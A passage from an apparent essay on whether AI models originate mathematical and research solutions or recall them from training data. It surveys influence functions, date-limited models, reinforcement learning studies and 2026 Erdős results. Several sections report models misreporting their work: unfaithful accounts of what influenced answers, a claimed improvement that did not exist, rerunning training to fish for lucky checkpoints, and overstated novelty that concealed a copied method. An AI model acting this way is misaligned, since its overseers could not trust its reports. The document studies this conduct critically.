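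4. Multiply the two sets of numbers weight by weight and add up the results. A large positive total means that the document pulled the weights in a direction that makes the answer more likely.

As a formula, this is

influence = g(answer) · H⁻¹ g(document)

where each g is a *gradient*, the list of effects from step 1 or 2, and H is the *Hessian*, a table that describes the resistance. For a model with 7 billion weights, H would contain 49 billion billion numbers, so researchers replace it with a much smaller approximation.

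The theory also assumes that training has brought the model to the lowest error it can reach, but developers usually stop training earlier. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual corrections for this change what the method estimates. Even the exact effect of removing one document varies with the random choices made in training. An influence score is therefore a clue about the route and can't replace the removal test.

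### The documents behind facts and the documents behind reasoning

The best-known study of this kind on large models is *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024). Two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, each answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, slopes of lines, and simple equations. Ruis and colleagues ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each answer and looked for the answer among the top 500.

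| Questions for which the top 500 documents contained the answer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning | 7.4% | 0% |

For 13 of the 20 two-step sums, the sample did contain the answer to at least one step, but the researchers found it in documents outside the top 500. The influential documents tended instead to show how to do the calculation. Explanations of how to find a slope, in code or in mathematics, appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence others with different numbers. This was mostly not true of factual questions, which each had their own influential documents.

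We would expect this if the models recalled the facts and worked out the sums. But the sample was a small part of the training data, so the models may have relied on rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely because the documents they found were so relevant, but they call their results evidence, not proof. The questions were also very easy. Even if a model learned a general procedure for slopes, we can't infer from that how a much later model proved a research theorem.

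Sindlinger and colleagues criticised earlier studies, including this one, for not checking that influence scores find the right documents, and ran such a check on small models. They trained one model on the full data and another on the same data without any of the sentences that had a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a particular fact. If only the first model learned the property, they knew which sentences had taught it and could test whether influence functions identified them. On average the methods found relevant sentences, but often ones that lacked the property. How well they did depended on the method, the size of the model and the property.

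The absence of an answer from the top 500 documents is weak evidence about any single question. The contrast between facts and reasoning is stronger evidence, because the same imperfect method produced both results. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) also supports this contrast. It reports that training on sequences generated by simple algorithms improves particular reasoning skills, and such sequences teach a model procedures without teaching it facts about the world. Attribution methods are also improving. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) adjusts a model in two opposite directions and compares how well the resulting versions predict each training text. This avoids calculating a gradient for every document, and its results agreed closely with those of models retrained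 from scratch.

### Planting a wrong answer

Researchers can also deliberately train a memory into a model and see whether the model reproduces it. In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly and trained it further to associate each one with a particular wrong answer. Separately, they added a misleading remark to the model's written reasoning, such as a claim that a reliable expert favoured a different option.

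The planted memory and the misleading remark could each change the final answer, in every subject and model tested. When they favoured different wrong answers, the model sometimes gave the one favoured by the memory and sometimes the one favoured by the remark. Recall and reasoning therefore both affect the answer, and a model doesn't simply use one and ignore the other.

Planted answers had less effect in mathematics and logic than in other subjects, and less effect on larger models. They also affected models trained with reinforcement learning less than models trained to imitate another model's reasoning. This gives some support to crediting today's models with their proofs, since these models are large and heavily trained with reinforcement learning. However, a single planted letter is very different from a memorised proof. In mathematics a model can also check a recalled answer against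 its own calculation, so it may correct wrong answers there while still relying on correct ones it remembers.

Wang and colleagues also found that, in a model with 8 billion weights, activity in a group of middle layers best predicted whether its answer would follow the planted memory or the written reasoning. Researchers could eventually use a signal like this to tell whether a particular answer came from memory or reasoning, without retraining the model.

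### Whether written reasoning shows the route

A model's chain of thought may not show how it reached its answer, even when it appears to work the answer out by trying an approach, failing, noticing why and repairing it. In the planting experiment, some models wrote arguments that led neatly to the wrong answer Wang and colleagues had planted, so those arguments justified an answer the model already had. Models that had learned by imitation did this more often.

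*Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) found a similar sign of recall by deleting the instructions from mathematics questions. Although they no longer had the question to reason from, some models still gave many correct answers, with exactly the same reasoning they had given for the full question.

When models report what they relied on, they also leave out things that changed their answers. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, applied a removal test to the prompt instead of the training data. They asked eleven leading models questions along with a user's suggested answer, then asked again four times without the suggestion. A suggestion counted as influential if the model gave that answer with the suggestion and at most once in the four tries without it. The models had been told to state in a final line what they had relied on.

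Nine of the eleven models named the suggestion in only 1–31% of the cases where it had influenced them. The other two named it more often, but also when it had made no difference. GPT-5 mini, for example, named it in 71% of the cases where it had been influential and 65% of the others. After Zhou and colleagues trained a model to acknowledge influences in its reasoning, it did so fairly accurately there, but the statement in its final answer was no more accurate than chance.

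These models failed to report an influence that was in their prompt, so there is little reason to expect them to report the influence of a paper they saw once during training. A statement such as "I derived this independently" is therefore almost worthless as evidence of where a solution came from. An AI system's account of its own research may also not match what it did. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proposed an addition to an existing model but tested a replacement for it. Records kept during the work let an auditor catch this kind of mismatch.

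Written reasoning can still be good evidence that the model's own reasoning produced the solution, if the answer depends on what was written. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) presents a way to estimate how much each written step contributed to the answer. The model was using the steps if it fails without them, but probably wasn't if researchers can change or delete most of them and get the same answer. Most models can't produce a long proof without writing out intermediate work, so a chain of thought is better evidence for a hard proof than for a multiple-choice answer. Even for a hard proof, the evidence isn't conclusive, because the crucial idea may take up one line, and that line may have come from memory.

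### Questioning the model about its solution

Examiners question a doctoral student partly to make sure that the thesis is her own. Questioning a model in the same way wouldn't show where its proof came from, whether its answers were good or bad, because understanding a proof and finding it are separate achievements.

Questioning can expose a student who bought her thesis because she usually hasn't studied it closely enough to defend it. A model that has memorised a proof may also have been trained on the textbooks, lecture notes and later papers that explain it, so it may be able to defend the proof anyway. A model questioned in a new conversation normally has no record of the earlier computation, so it uses the finished proof to construct a plausible account of how somebody might have found it.

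It is more useful to ask the model to prove a variant that nobody has published. If it succeeds, it has an ability that could have produced the original proof. This makes reasoning a more credible explanation, but it doesn't show that the model used that ability the first time.

### When recall and reasoning overlap

All these tests assume that recall and reasoning are different, which a critic can deny. All reasoning uses recalled material, even if only the single-digit products in a long multiplication. Many cases fall between reciting a proof and deriving it from axioms. A model can recall a proof and change the notation, recall an outline and fill in the details, or recall that a certain trick usually works on problems of this kind. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) describes models that, given a new problem, recall a memorised pattern of reasoning from a similar one and miss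 the details that differ. It's hard to say whether that is bad reasoning or misplaced recall. The planting experiment found both recall and reasoning in the same answers. The critic argues that if there is no boundary between the two, "the model's own reasoning produced it" has no definite meaning.

The best reply is to ask about each step rather than the whole proof: whether the model recalled the step and, if so, whether somebody had already taken it *for this problem*. For example, to prove that n³ − n is always a multiple of 6, a solver may recall how to factorise the expression and that three consecutive whole numbers always include a multiple of 3. Neither fact is a solution to the problem. A solver that saw for itself how to combine them did the part that nobody had done for it, while one that recalled the combination from a textbook recalled the solution.

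On this reply, credit comes in degrees, which is how Sosa treats Morris. The removal test already measures dependence by degree. If models succeed 90% of the time with the copy and 45% without it, at least half of their successes with the copy depended on it, and "partly" is a more accurate answer than yes or no. But anyone who wants a simple verdict on a whole proof has to choose a threshold, and no threshold seems better than nearby ones. The written steps may also differ from the steps of the model's internal computation.

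These difficulties affect the cases in the middle. A difference of 5 points is still a very different result from a difference of 88, even though the range between them is continuous. The greater obstacle for the proofs of 2026 is practical, since only the companies that built the models could retrain them without a particular text, and doing so would be very expensive. Researchers who want to run the full removal test have to use models small enough to train many times, on data they choose.

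## What models do when their training data is controlled

When researchers control a model's training data, they can test whether it reaches solutions that are absent from that data, even in a similar form. People who think a model can only repeat what it has read expect it to fail. Those who think models recombine known ideas expect new combinations but no new concepts, while those who think models can reason for themselves don't rule out new concepts in advance.

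### Models that learned nothing after a certain date

A *date-limited* model learns only from text written before a chosen date. If it arrives at a later discovery, it can't have recalled it.

Demis Hassabis has proposed training a system on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he would regard success as proof of artificial general intelligence.

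Much of the material was already in print by 1911. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and in 1907 he had argued that someone in a closed box can't tell gravity from steady acceleration. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. In 1911 Einstein calculated how far the sun's gravity bends starlight and got about 0.83 seconds of arc, half of what the finished theory gives. The idea that matter curves space and time was still missing, as were the equations for calculating by how much.

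A model that passed Hassabis's test would have had Einstein's partial work in its training data. A cutoff of 1900 would remove that help and make the test much harder.

Several teams have built models trained only on text from before a cutoff date, but all are much smaller than leading modern models. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) lists talkie among the largest such models, but talkie was trained on less than 2% as much text as DeepSeek's base model.

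Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has come closest to running the relativity test. His model, Machina Mirabilis, was meant to contain only knowledge written down before 1900. Zhang (2026) describes the results in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in China's Science and Technology Daily that draws on a feature in Nature. Hla prompted the model with descriptions of phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also included the thought experiment about a man in a lift, which had led Einstein towards general relativity and is itself a partial solution. The model once produced the idea that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It mostly failed, producing plausible sentences in the style of old physics that didn't connect the phenomena.

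We can conclude little from this about what models can originate, because the model was small and its training text was poorly transcribed. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books did only 30% as well, for the same amount of computing, as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. But the original ChatGPT was trained on the modern web and was still very bad at research mathematics. Even the larger historical model would probably fail to find general relativity, and we would learn little about why.

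They also ran a test that was easier to score, showing date-limited models a few functions in Python, a programming language from 1991, and asking for new ones. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was correct. The models did far worse than modern ones with the same design, though they improved slowly with scale. Every success was a one-line program or a small change to an example in the prompt. In one case the example encoded a word by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

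Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. Perhaps it does, but changing one character was enough, so the model could easily have succeeded by luck in 100 attempts. In any case, the prompt contained something very close to the answer.

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that language models would fail the relativity test for a deeper reason. Einstein had too few observations to find his theory as a pattern in data. He also couldn't have deduced his axioms, because deduction starts from axioms. Discovery therefore needs *abduction*, which means proposing a new explanation, and Zahavy thinks language models are structurally incapable of the leap this requires. He concedes that a modern model could plausibly do the deductions if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions.

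One experiment gives Zahavy's view some support. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues gave an orbit-prediction model data from many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. According to Zhang, the model produced a different law of gravity for each system, and every one was wrong. The data contained everything needed to find the correct law. But this model only predicts orbits, whereas a reasoning model can propose a law in words, work out its consequences and try another. Zahavy's argument rules out two ways of finding new axioms, but it doesn't rule out this kind of trial and error as a third.

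### How later knowledge leaks in

A date-limited model is useful only if its training data excludes information from after the cutoff. An earlier 7-billion-weight version of talkie had learned that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936 and could name New Deal laws. The 13-billion-weight version has also learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany, despite a filter designed to remove anachronistic documents.

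Later knowledge can reach a model in several ways. A library catalogue may give the wrong date for a book, or an old text may come with a modern introduction and footnotes. Modern transcription software reads bad scans better than older software, but it sometimes adds words that aren't there, and Levine and colleagues found that it inserted modern facts into old pages. Turning a model into a chatbot can also introduce later knowledge, because this usually involves examples or grades from a modern model. After that stage, the smaller talkie model wrote in numbered lists like those on a modern website.

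Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took unusual care over this when they built TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights and a 1913 cutoff. In its chat training, they allowed only answers whose words came from a historical source passage, apart from a short list of common function words. They then asked their model and several others about 1,744 historical events. The table shows how often each chat model gave correct information about an event beyond what the question contained, even if it got the year wrong. The TypewriterLM results are for the version that leaked more.

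| Model | Cutoff | Weights | Knew earlier events | Knew later events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.34 billion | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The low figures in the last column are weaker evidence of clean training data than they look. TimeCapsuleLLM also recalled almost nothing from before its cutoff, so we can't infer from its score of zero whether later text leaked into its data. TypewriterLM recalled about a fifth of the earlier events, most of which its training text presumably covered. If it recalls leaked events just as readily, about 3% of the later events (0.6 / 20.3) had leaked into its data. The true share could be higher, since a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents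 than an earlier one and so is harder to recall.

Luo and colleagues traced two of the leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to misdated serials. The library's date for a journal can be the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s passes the filter if the first volume came out before 1913. This error is especially serious for the relativity test because Nature began in 1869, so the same filter could let in its articles on Einstein's theory.

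A common check on a date cutoff is to measure surprise, which is higher when the model gives a lower probability to a description of an event. Surprise should rise for events after the cutoff, and it does in date-limited models, while it stays roughly flat in a modern model. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese with an 1840 cutoff, reports a similar rise in other models of older Chinese text, including one whose training data contained the history used as the test. A rise in surprise is therefore not enough to confirm the cutoff, since it can come from a model's general bias towards older writing.

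### Asking a modern model to forget

*Time Machine Experiments* notes that telling a strong modern model to ignore everything after 1911 doesn't reliably work, especially when the later knowledge bears only indirectly on the question. This approach would take far fewer resources than training a model only on earlier text.

Disguising the problem has a similar weakness. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a 20-billion-parameter model pairs of rival explanations and asked which one reinterpreted the evidence, as relativity reinterpreted the facts that Hendrik Lorentz had explained with an aether. The test used three historical episodes and two invented ones. The model chose correctly in 87% of 60 trials when the real names were left in, but scored only 48% when every name was replaced, and guessing would have given 50%. Even with the names replaced, it got relativity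 right every time, because the theory's characteristic formula is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. The test covered only five episodes and one small model, but it suggests that a model can seem to have good judgement about scientific revolutions when it has only read how they ended.

In *The Value of Not Knowing*, D'Ambrosio, Albalak and colleagues (2026) made models that had modern knowledge except on one topic, such as vaccination or dental hygiene. They trained models with 1 billion weights from scratch on filtered data, and made models with 7 billion partly forget the topic through long further training without it. They asked each model to solve problems in that topic. The ignorant models' first ideas scored higher for both novelty and usefulness than those of models that knew the topic.

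These scores count against the assumption that a model can't contribute anything useful on topics missing from its training data. But the scores were for proposals that no one had shown to work. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had learned about the topics, developed the initial ideas into full proposals, so only the initial ideas are evidence of what a model can do without that knowledge.

### Teaching the parts and withholding the combination

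Researchers get much tighter control over what a model has learned if they invent the skills themselves. In September 2025, Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a language model functions that had meaningless names and changed strings of letters. For example, if one function reverses a word and another adds an x to the end, applying them to "cat" in that order gives "tacx", and the opposite order gives "xtac". To answer a question about a combination, the model had to remember what each function did and apply one to the result of the other, because it had learned them separately and no longer saw their definitions.

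Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions enabled the model to solve pairs it had never seen and chains longer than any in its training. Training it to imitate correct worked answers to the same questions did not have this effect. The ability also carried over to an arithmetic game, as long as the model already knew the game's basic steps. The researchers knew that the combinations were absent from the training on these functions, so recall can't explain the results. As in Skill-Mix, though, the model did not have to choose which skills to combine, because they were named in the question.

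The OMEGA benchmark, which Yiyou Sun and colleagues released in June 2025, asks for more. Programs generate mathematical problems of known types, so the researchers can decide exactly which types a model practises on. They based the three kinds of test on Boden's three kinds of creativity:

- **Exploratory** tests use harder problems of a familiar type. A model that has learned to count the rectangles whose corners are corners of a regular octagon (there are 6) might have to do the same for a regular twelve-sided figure (15).
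- **Compositional** tests need two skills together that the model has practised only separately.
- **Transformative** tests look familiar, but the usual method fails or takes far too long. A model that has learned to count arrangements by listing them might meet a case with billions of arrangements, where only an argument from symmetry will do.

Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen models for each of three kinds of test. The models improved notably on the exploratory tests, only a little on the compositional ones, and hardly at all on the transformative ones.

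A difference in training may explain why the results on combinations look inconsistent with Yuan's. Yuan's model practised combining some functions before it had to combine others, while the OMEGA models practised each skill alone. When Yuan and colleagues used reinforcement learning on single functions only, their model did not learn to combine them either. Zhao and colleagues had found the same with short texts, where practice on single skills barely helped and practice on combinations helped a lot. It seems that a model has to learn combining as a skill in its own right, and can then apply it to new material.

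The transformative results fit the view that models recombine and don't invent. However, these were small models from 2025, trained on a few narrow types of problem. When a model has earned rewards only by listing cases, its training hasn't reinforced any other method. OMEGA shows that this training didn't teach the models to change method, but it doesn't show that no training could.

### A training method the models had not seen

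Recent research provides harder problems than string functions, and a model can't have read a paper that came out after its training data ended. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better way of training language models. They compared the results with a human invention from January 2026 that neither model had seen.

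The human method is called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO. In ordinary reinforcement learning on programming problems, a failed attempt yields one number, the reward. But a program that crashes also produces an error message with information about what went wrong. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how SDPO uses this message. The model predicts the tokens of the answer again with the message in its context. Training then moves the model's predictions without the message closer to its predictions with the message.

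Each AI system had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. It had to think of a method, program it, test it and improve on a strong existing one. On a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower, and it achieved only 15% when training times were equal. Even this small gain seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although Fable 5 claimed one in its write-up. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones, and Fable 5 described the repeats in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In their write-ups, both models presented their methods as more novel than they were, even where their reasoning showed which earlier work they had used.

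Newer models were released before the study was finished, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Its account didn't mention the method, although it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Claude Fable 5.1 began to build SDPO but stopped after several bad results. Neither model matched the original paper's results, and a model that was given the paper's text didn't either.

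So part of the difficulty lay in making an idea work, as Owen and Bye conclude. This affects how we should read the first result. If a model that knows the answer still can't get the full gain, a model that doesn't know it may have had a good idea and dropped it after a faulty experiment.

The study also had no human control group. SDPO is one success out of all the training methods that researchers tried around that time, and most of the others presumably did no better than Sol's. A human team with the same 3,000 hours might have found nothing comparable. In TasteVal, which included human experts, the best model used its computing time more efficiently than the experts did, but the tasks rewarded good combinations of known components and didn't require a new method. The company Prime Intellect had similar results when it tested AI agents without internet access. No run produced a fundamentally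 new method, and the winning ingredients all resembled published ones.

Sol and Fable 5 therefore failed to reach a solution outside their training data on one problem, and nobody has measured how hard that problem is for people. This is evidence against claims that models could reliably invent such methods in mid-2026, but not evidence of a fixed limit on what models can do.

### Training data that the model makes itself

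All these experiments restrict what a model can learn from people's writing. A model can also learn from material that no person produced. The clearest example is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017. It started with the rules of Go and random weights and learned by playing against itself.

Given a position, its network produced a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. Before each move, a search procedure used these outputs to look ahead 1,600 times, and it usually found a better move than the one the network had rated most probable. After the game, training adjusted the network to give higher probabilities to the moves the search had selected and to bring its estimates closer to the actual result. These improvements made the search stronger in the next game. Because the system played against itself, its opponent was always as strong as it was.

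After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. During training it rediscovered standard corner sequences that people had developed over centuries, and it later preferred variations that professionals did not play. A similar network that DeepMind trained on human games predicted professionals' moves more accurately but played worse. D'Ambrosio and colleagues attribute AlphaGo Zero's unfamiliar strategies to its training without human games.

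The data contained no human games, so those strategies can't have come from them. A system can therefore reach solutions that no human text contains, at least in a game where a computer can generate endless practice and determine every result with certainty.

Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming has one of these advantages, since a computer can often check the answer. But language models start from human writing rather than random weights, and most of their practice problems come from a fixed list. *Test-Time Self-Distillation* also points out that pass-or-fail rewards give the model nothing to learn from until it has found a solution. If all its attempts at a problem fail, they get the same reward, so the training procedure has no basis for favoring any of them. Go doesn't have this problem, even for a beginner, because every game has a winner.

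### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

This drawback led to a dispute in 2025. Researchers on one side held that reinforcement learning only makes a model do more often what it could already do. To test this they used *pass-at-k*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the rest, then

pass-at-k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

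A model can improve at one attempt and get worse at many. The table gives an invented example with two problems.

| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on problem A | 2% | 60% |
| Success rate on problem B | 1% | 0% |
| Average pass-at-1 | 1.5% | 30% |
| Average pass-at-256 | About 96% | 50% |

In April 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in real models, for mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with a single attempt. As the number of attempts, k, grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and overtook them, in one case by about nine percentage points at k = 128. The base models could also solve nearly every problem that their trained versions could. This fits well with the earlier result, in which a base model solved all 29 word problems within 64 tries. Yue and colleagues found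 that a model could learn to solve problems its base model couldn't by training on a stronger model's worked solutions, but then the new solutions come from another solver.

Critics replied that a high pass-at-k can reflect lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition that researchers often use to test models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues had read some of the reasoning behind the base models' rarest successes and found much of it sound. But when Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct, the trained models stayed ahead at large k too.

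Other researchers changed how the model was trained. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia ran reinforcement learning for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, including logic puzzles. Their small model then solved some problems that its base model had failed on every attempt, and it improved most where the base model had been weakest. In September 2025, Sun and several of the OMEGA researchers chose families of programming problems that a base model never solved, however often they sampled it. They trained it first with partial credit for passing some of the tests, then with credit only for fully correct programs. Its success rate stayed near zero for a long time, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The new skills carried over to related problems and to some combinations, but hardly to problems that needed a different approach.

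I think the two sides' findings are compatible.

Saying that a base model "could already" solve a problem means little unless the number of attempts, k, is specified, because a language model gives every possible text some probability and so could solve any problem given enough attempts. If each round of training doubles the chance of some behaviour, 40 rounds turn a chance of one in a trillion into near certainty. Nobody would say that AlphaGo Zero's random starting network could already play championship Go. Short training on a fixed list of problems mostly strengthens what a model already does occasionally, while long training with easier steps along the way can lead it to solutions that its starting version would never have produced in practice.

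Partial credit makes it harder to say who solved the problem, because the model can learn from it which failed attempts were on the right track. This is a kind of hint, though a weak one if a computer scores every program by the same rule.

### A solution found in training and recalled later

A model that finds a proof during training and later recites it still deserves credit for solving the problem, just as a mathematician does for a theorem she proved and remembers. A definition that requires the solution to be absent from the training data wrongly excludes this case, because the model's own graded attempts are part of that data. The definition should disregard training data that the model itself produced.

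Researchers who control a model's training data also have to define "itself". Developers often train a model on solutions that another model wrote. If the trained model recites one of them, the solution still originated with the other model. The case is harder when an earlier version of the same model wrote the solution, because each round of training changes the weights. It seems best to credit the whole line of versions, as long as none of them learned the solution from outside. GPT-6 Astra's partial copy of SDPO doesn't meet this condition, because the idea came from a human paper.

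It also matters what the model was rewarded for. If the reward depended only on the final answer, the model may have guessed the number and learned to repeat it, in which case there is no solution to credit to it. Many practice problems come with an answer because a person solved them first, so the model's solution is at most new to the model. An open problem has no answer key, but a proof checker such as Lean can check a proof without one, and a proof found in training is as much the model's own as one found later.

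"It proved this in a single attempt" suggests that the model can solve problems of that difficulty in one attempt at run time, but a proof recalled from training is no evidence of that. Usually only the developer can check, by searching the training records for the problem and counting the failures before the first success.

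## Four mathematical results of 2026 under each definition

Outsiders can neither search nor control the training data of the models behind the best-known mathematical results of 2026, so the evidence about those results has to come from the proofs, people's prompts, and mathematicians who know the literature. If no trained model can originate anything, then no model originated any of these proofs, whatever they contain. Under the other definitions, the answer depends on the details of each case.

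### Erdős problem 728

The factorial n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Problem 728 is about when a! × b! divides n! × k!, where k is the amount by which a + b exceeds n. For example, with a = 6, b = 5 and n = 10, k is 1, and 10! × 1! is 42 times 6! × 5!. Erdős wanted to know how large k can be as n grows, when a and b must each stay at least a fixed fraction of n away from both 0 and n. The AI systems proved that k can be close to any chosen multiple of log n for infinitely many n.

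Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, translated the computer-checked proof into ordinary mathematics. The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, and the question becomes whether C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m), where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y things from x. You can check this one prime at a time. Ernst Kummer proved in 1852 that the number of times a prime p divides C(2m, m) equals the number of carries when you add m to itself in base p. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, and adding it to itself takes two carries, so C(10, 5) = 252 is divisible by 2² but not by 2³.

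So the proof needs an m that produces many carries in every small prime base, with none of the numbers from m + 1 to m + k divisible by an unusually high power of a small prime. Most numbers meet both conditions. The proof counts the failures between M and 2M for each relevant prime, and the total is smaller than the number of candidates, so at least one candidate meets both conditions for every relevant prime.

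Kevin Barreto announced a first version on 4 January. GPT-5.2 Pro had written an argument and Aristotle had turned it into Lean. But the wording on Bloom's website was vague, and other users decided that this version covered only part of what Erdős had meant. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version the users had agreed on. It replied that it could, and Aristotle produced the formal proof on 6 January.

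People on the forum briefly believed that the second proof used a person's mathematical observation. Barreto explained that it didn't, and Tao vouched for the result as autonomous. Such an observation would have been a partial solution, so the systems would no longer have met a definition that requires solving the problem without help. It would not have changed the result under definitions based on whether the solution was in the training data or whether its ideas were new.

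Without that observation, people's main contribution was the forum's clarification, which specified what to prove but not how. Problem 728 therefore passes the no-hints test, unless one counts Barreto and Price's request for a different approach as a hint. GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle share the credit.

Whether the solution was absent from the training data is harder to judge. A forum user called KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI was supposed to have solved first, didn't find one here. But the literature did contain closely related results. Carl Pomerance had shown in 2015 that, for each fixed k, the number m + k divides C(2m, m) for almost every m. Like the AI proof, his used Kummer's theorem and the fact that the digits of most numbers behave as if they were random. When forum users asked him about the AI proof, he replied on 11 January that a modification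 of his method should give a similar result. It would need one extra lemma, identical to one in the AI proof. He then wrote up the extension.

Sothanaphan cites an older result that is closer still, the published solutions to a problem that Erdős set in a journal in 1968. They show that when k is a small enough multiple of log m, the product (m + 1)(m + 2)…(m + k) divides C(2m, m) for almost every m. C(m + k, k) is that product divided by k!, so it also divides C(2m, m). The case of small multiples of log n therefore follows from the old result in one line. The case of large multiples doesn't, and nobody seems to have written down a proof of it before. Above about 0.72 log m, the product usually doesn't divide C(2m, m), so a proof has to use the division by k!.

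So the training data certainly included the method but probably not the theorem. Someone who counts only copies, paraphrases and equivalent problems as matches will say the systems originated the solution, while someone who also counts a method that needs adapting will say the systems didn't. A complete list of the training data wouldn't settle their disagreement.

The proof also has no obviously new component. Kummer's theorem, random digits and adding up the failures are all standard, although nobody had combined them for this purpose. The proof therefore meets only the lenient version of the requirement for a new idea, not the strict one.

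Problem 728 does worst on the comparison with peers. Pomerance quickly saw how to derive the result from his own paper. This is partly hindsight, since he already knew the result was true, but few people had worked on the problem in its final form, and he may well have been able to solve it unprompted. A competent specialist would have had a good chance of solving it.

The extension of 5 January is the best evidence of the model's own reasoning. Forum users had only just agreed on the version they wanted, and the model adapted its argument to fit. It can't have memorised that exchange, though it may have remembered a similar argument. The lemma it shares with Pomerance is weak evidence of copying, because the lemma limits the power of a prime in a product of k consecutive numbers, and anyone taking this route would want something like it. AI systems also solved problems 729 and 401 within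 the next week, and people noticed afterwards that modifications of the same argument would solve both.

### The unit distance conjecture

The number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane depends on how the points are arranged. A large square grid with unit spacing has about 2n such pairs, because a typical point has four neighbours and each pair involves two points. Erdős found that a finer grid has more. Since 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², a typical point in the unit grid has 16 others at a distance of √65. Shrinking the grid until that distance is one unit gives about 8n pairs.

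Other numbers are sums of two squares in even more ways. Erdős got about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, for some constant c, by choosing these numbers well. This eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of n but grows more slowly than n^1.01, or any other fixed power above 1. In 1946 he conjectured that no arrangement could beat this by a fixed power of n. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is about n^(4/3).

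In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. For some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large values of n for which n points can be arranged with at least n^(1 + δ) unit distances.

The model's construction generalises the grid. If we treat the grid point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi, the different ways of writing 65 as a sum of two squares come from the ways of factoring 65 into numbers of this form. Erdős stayed in this number system and used more and more primes, but each new prime helps less than the last. The model's construction instead uses a sequence of ever larger number systems in which the same few primes keep splitting. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in 1964 that infinite sequences of suitable systems exist.

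Invented figures show why this gives a fixed power. Suppose each step up in size multiplies the number of points by 1,000 and the number of unit-distance neighbours of a typical point by 1.1. After d steps there are n = 1,000^d points, and a typical point has 1.1^d neighbours. Since log 1.1 / log 1,000 is about 0.014, that is about n^0.014 neighbours, however large n becomes. The hard part is showing that the number of neighbours does multiply at each step while the number of points doesn't grow too fast.

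Mathematicians improved the proof almost immediately. Several shortened it, and Will Sawin of Princeton worked out an explicit exponent of 1.014. They had already seen the model's proof, so under the no-hints standard they originated the improvements but not the refutation.

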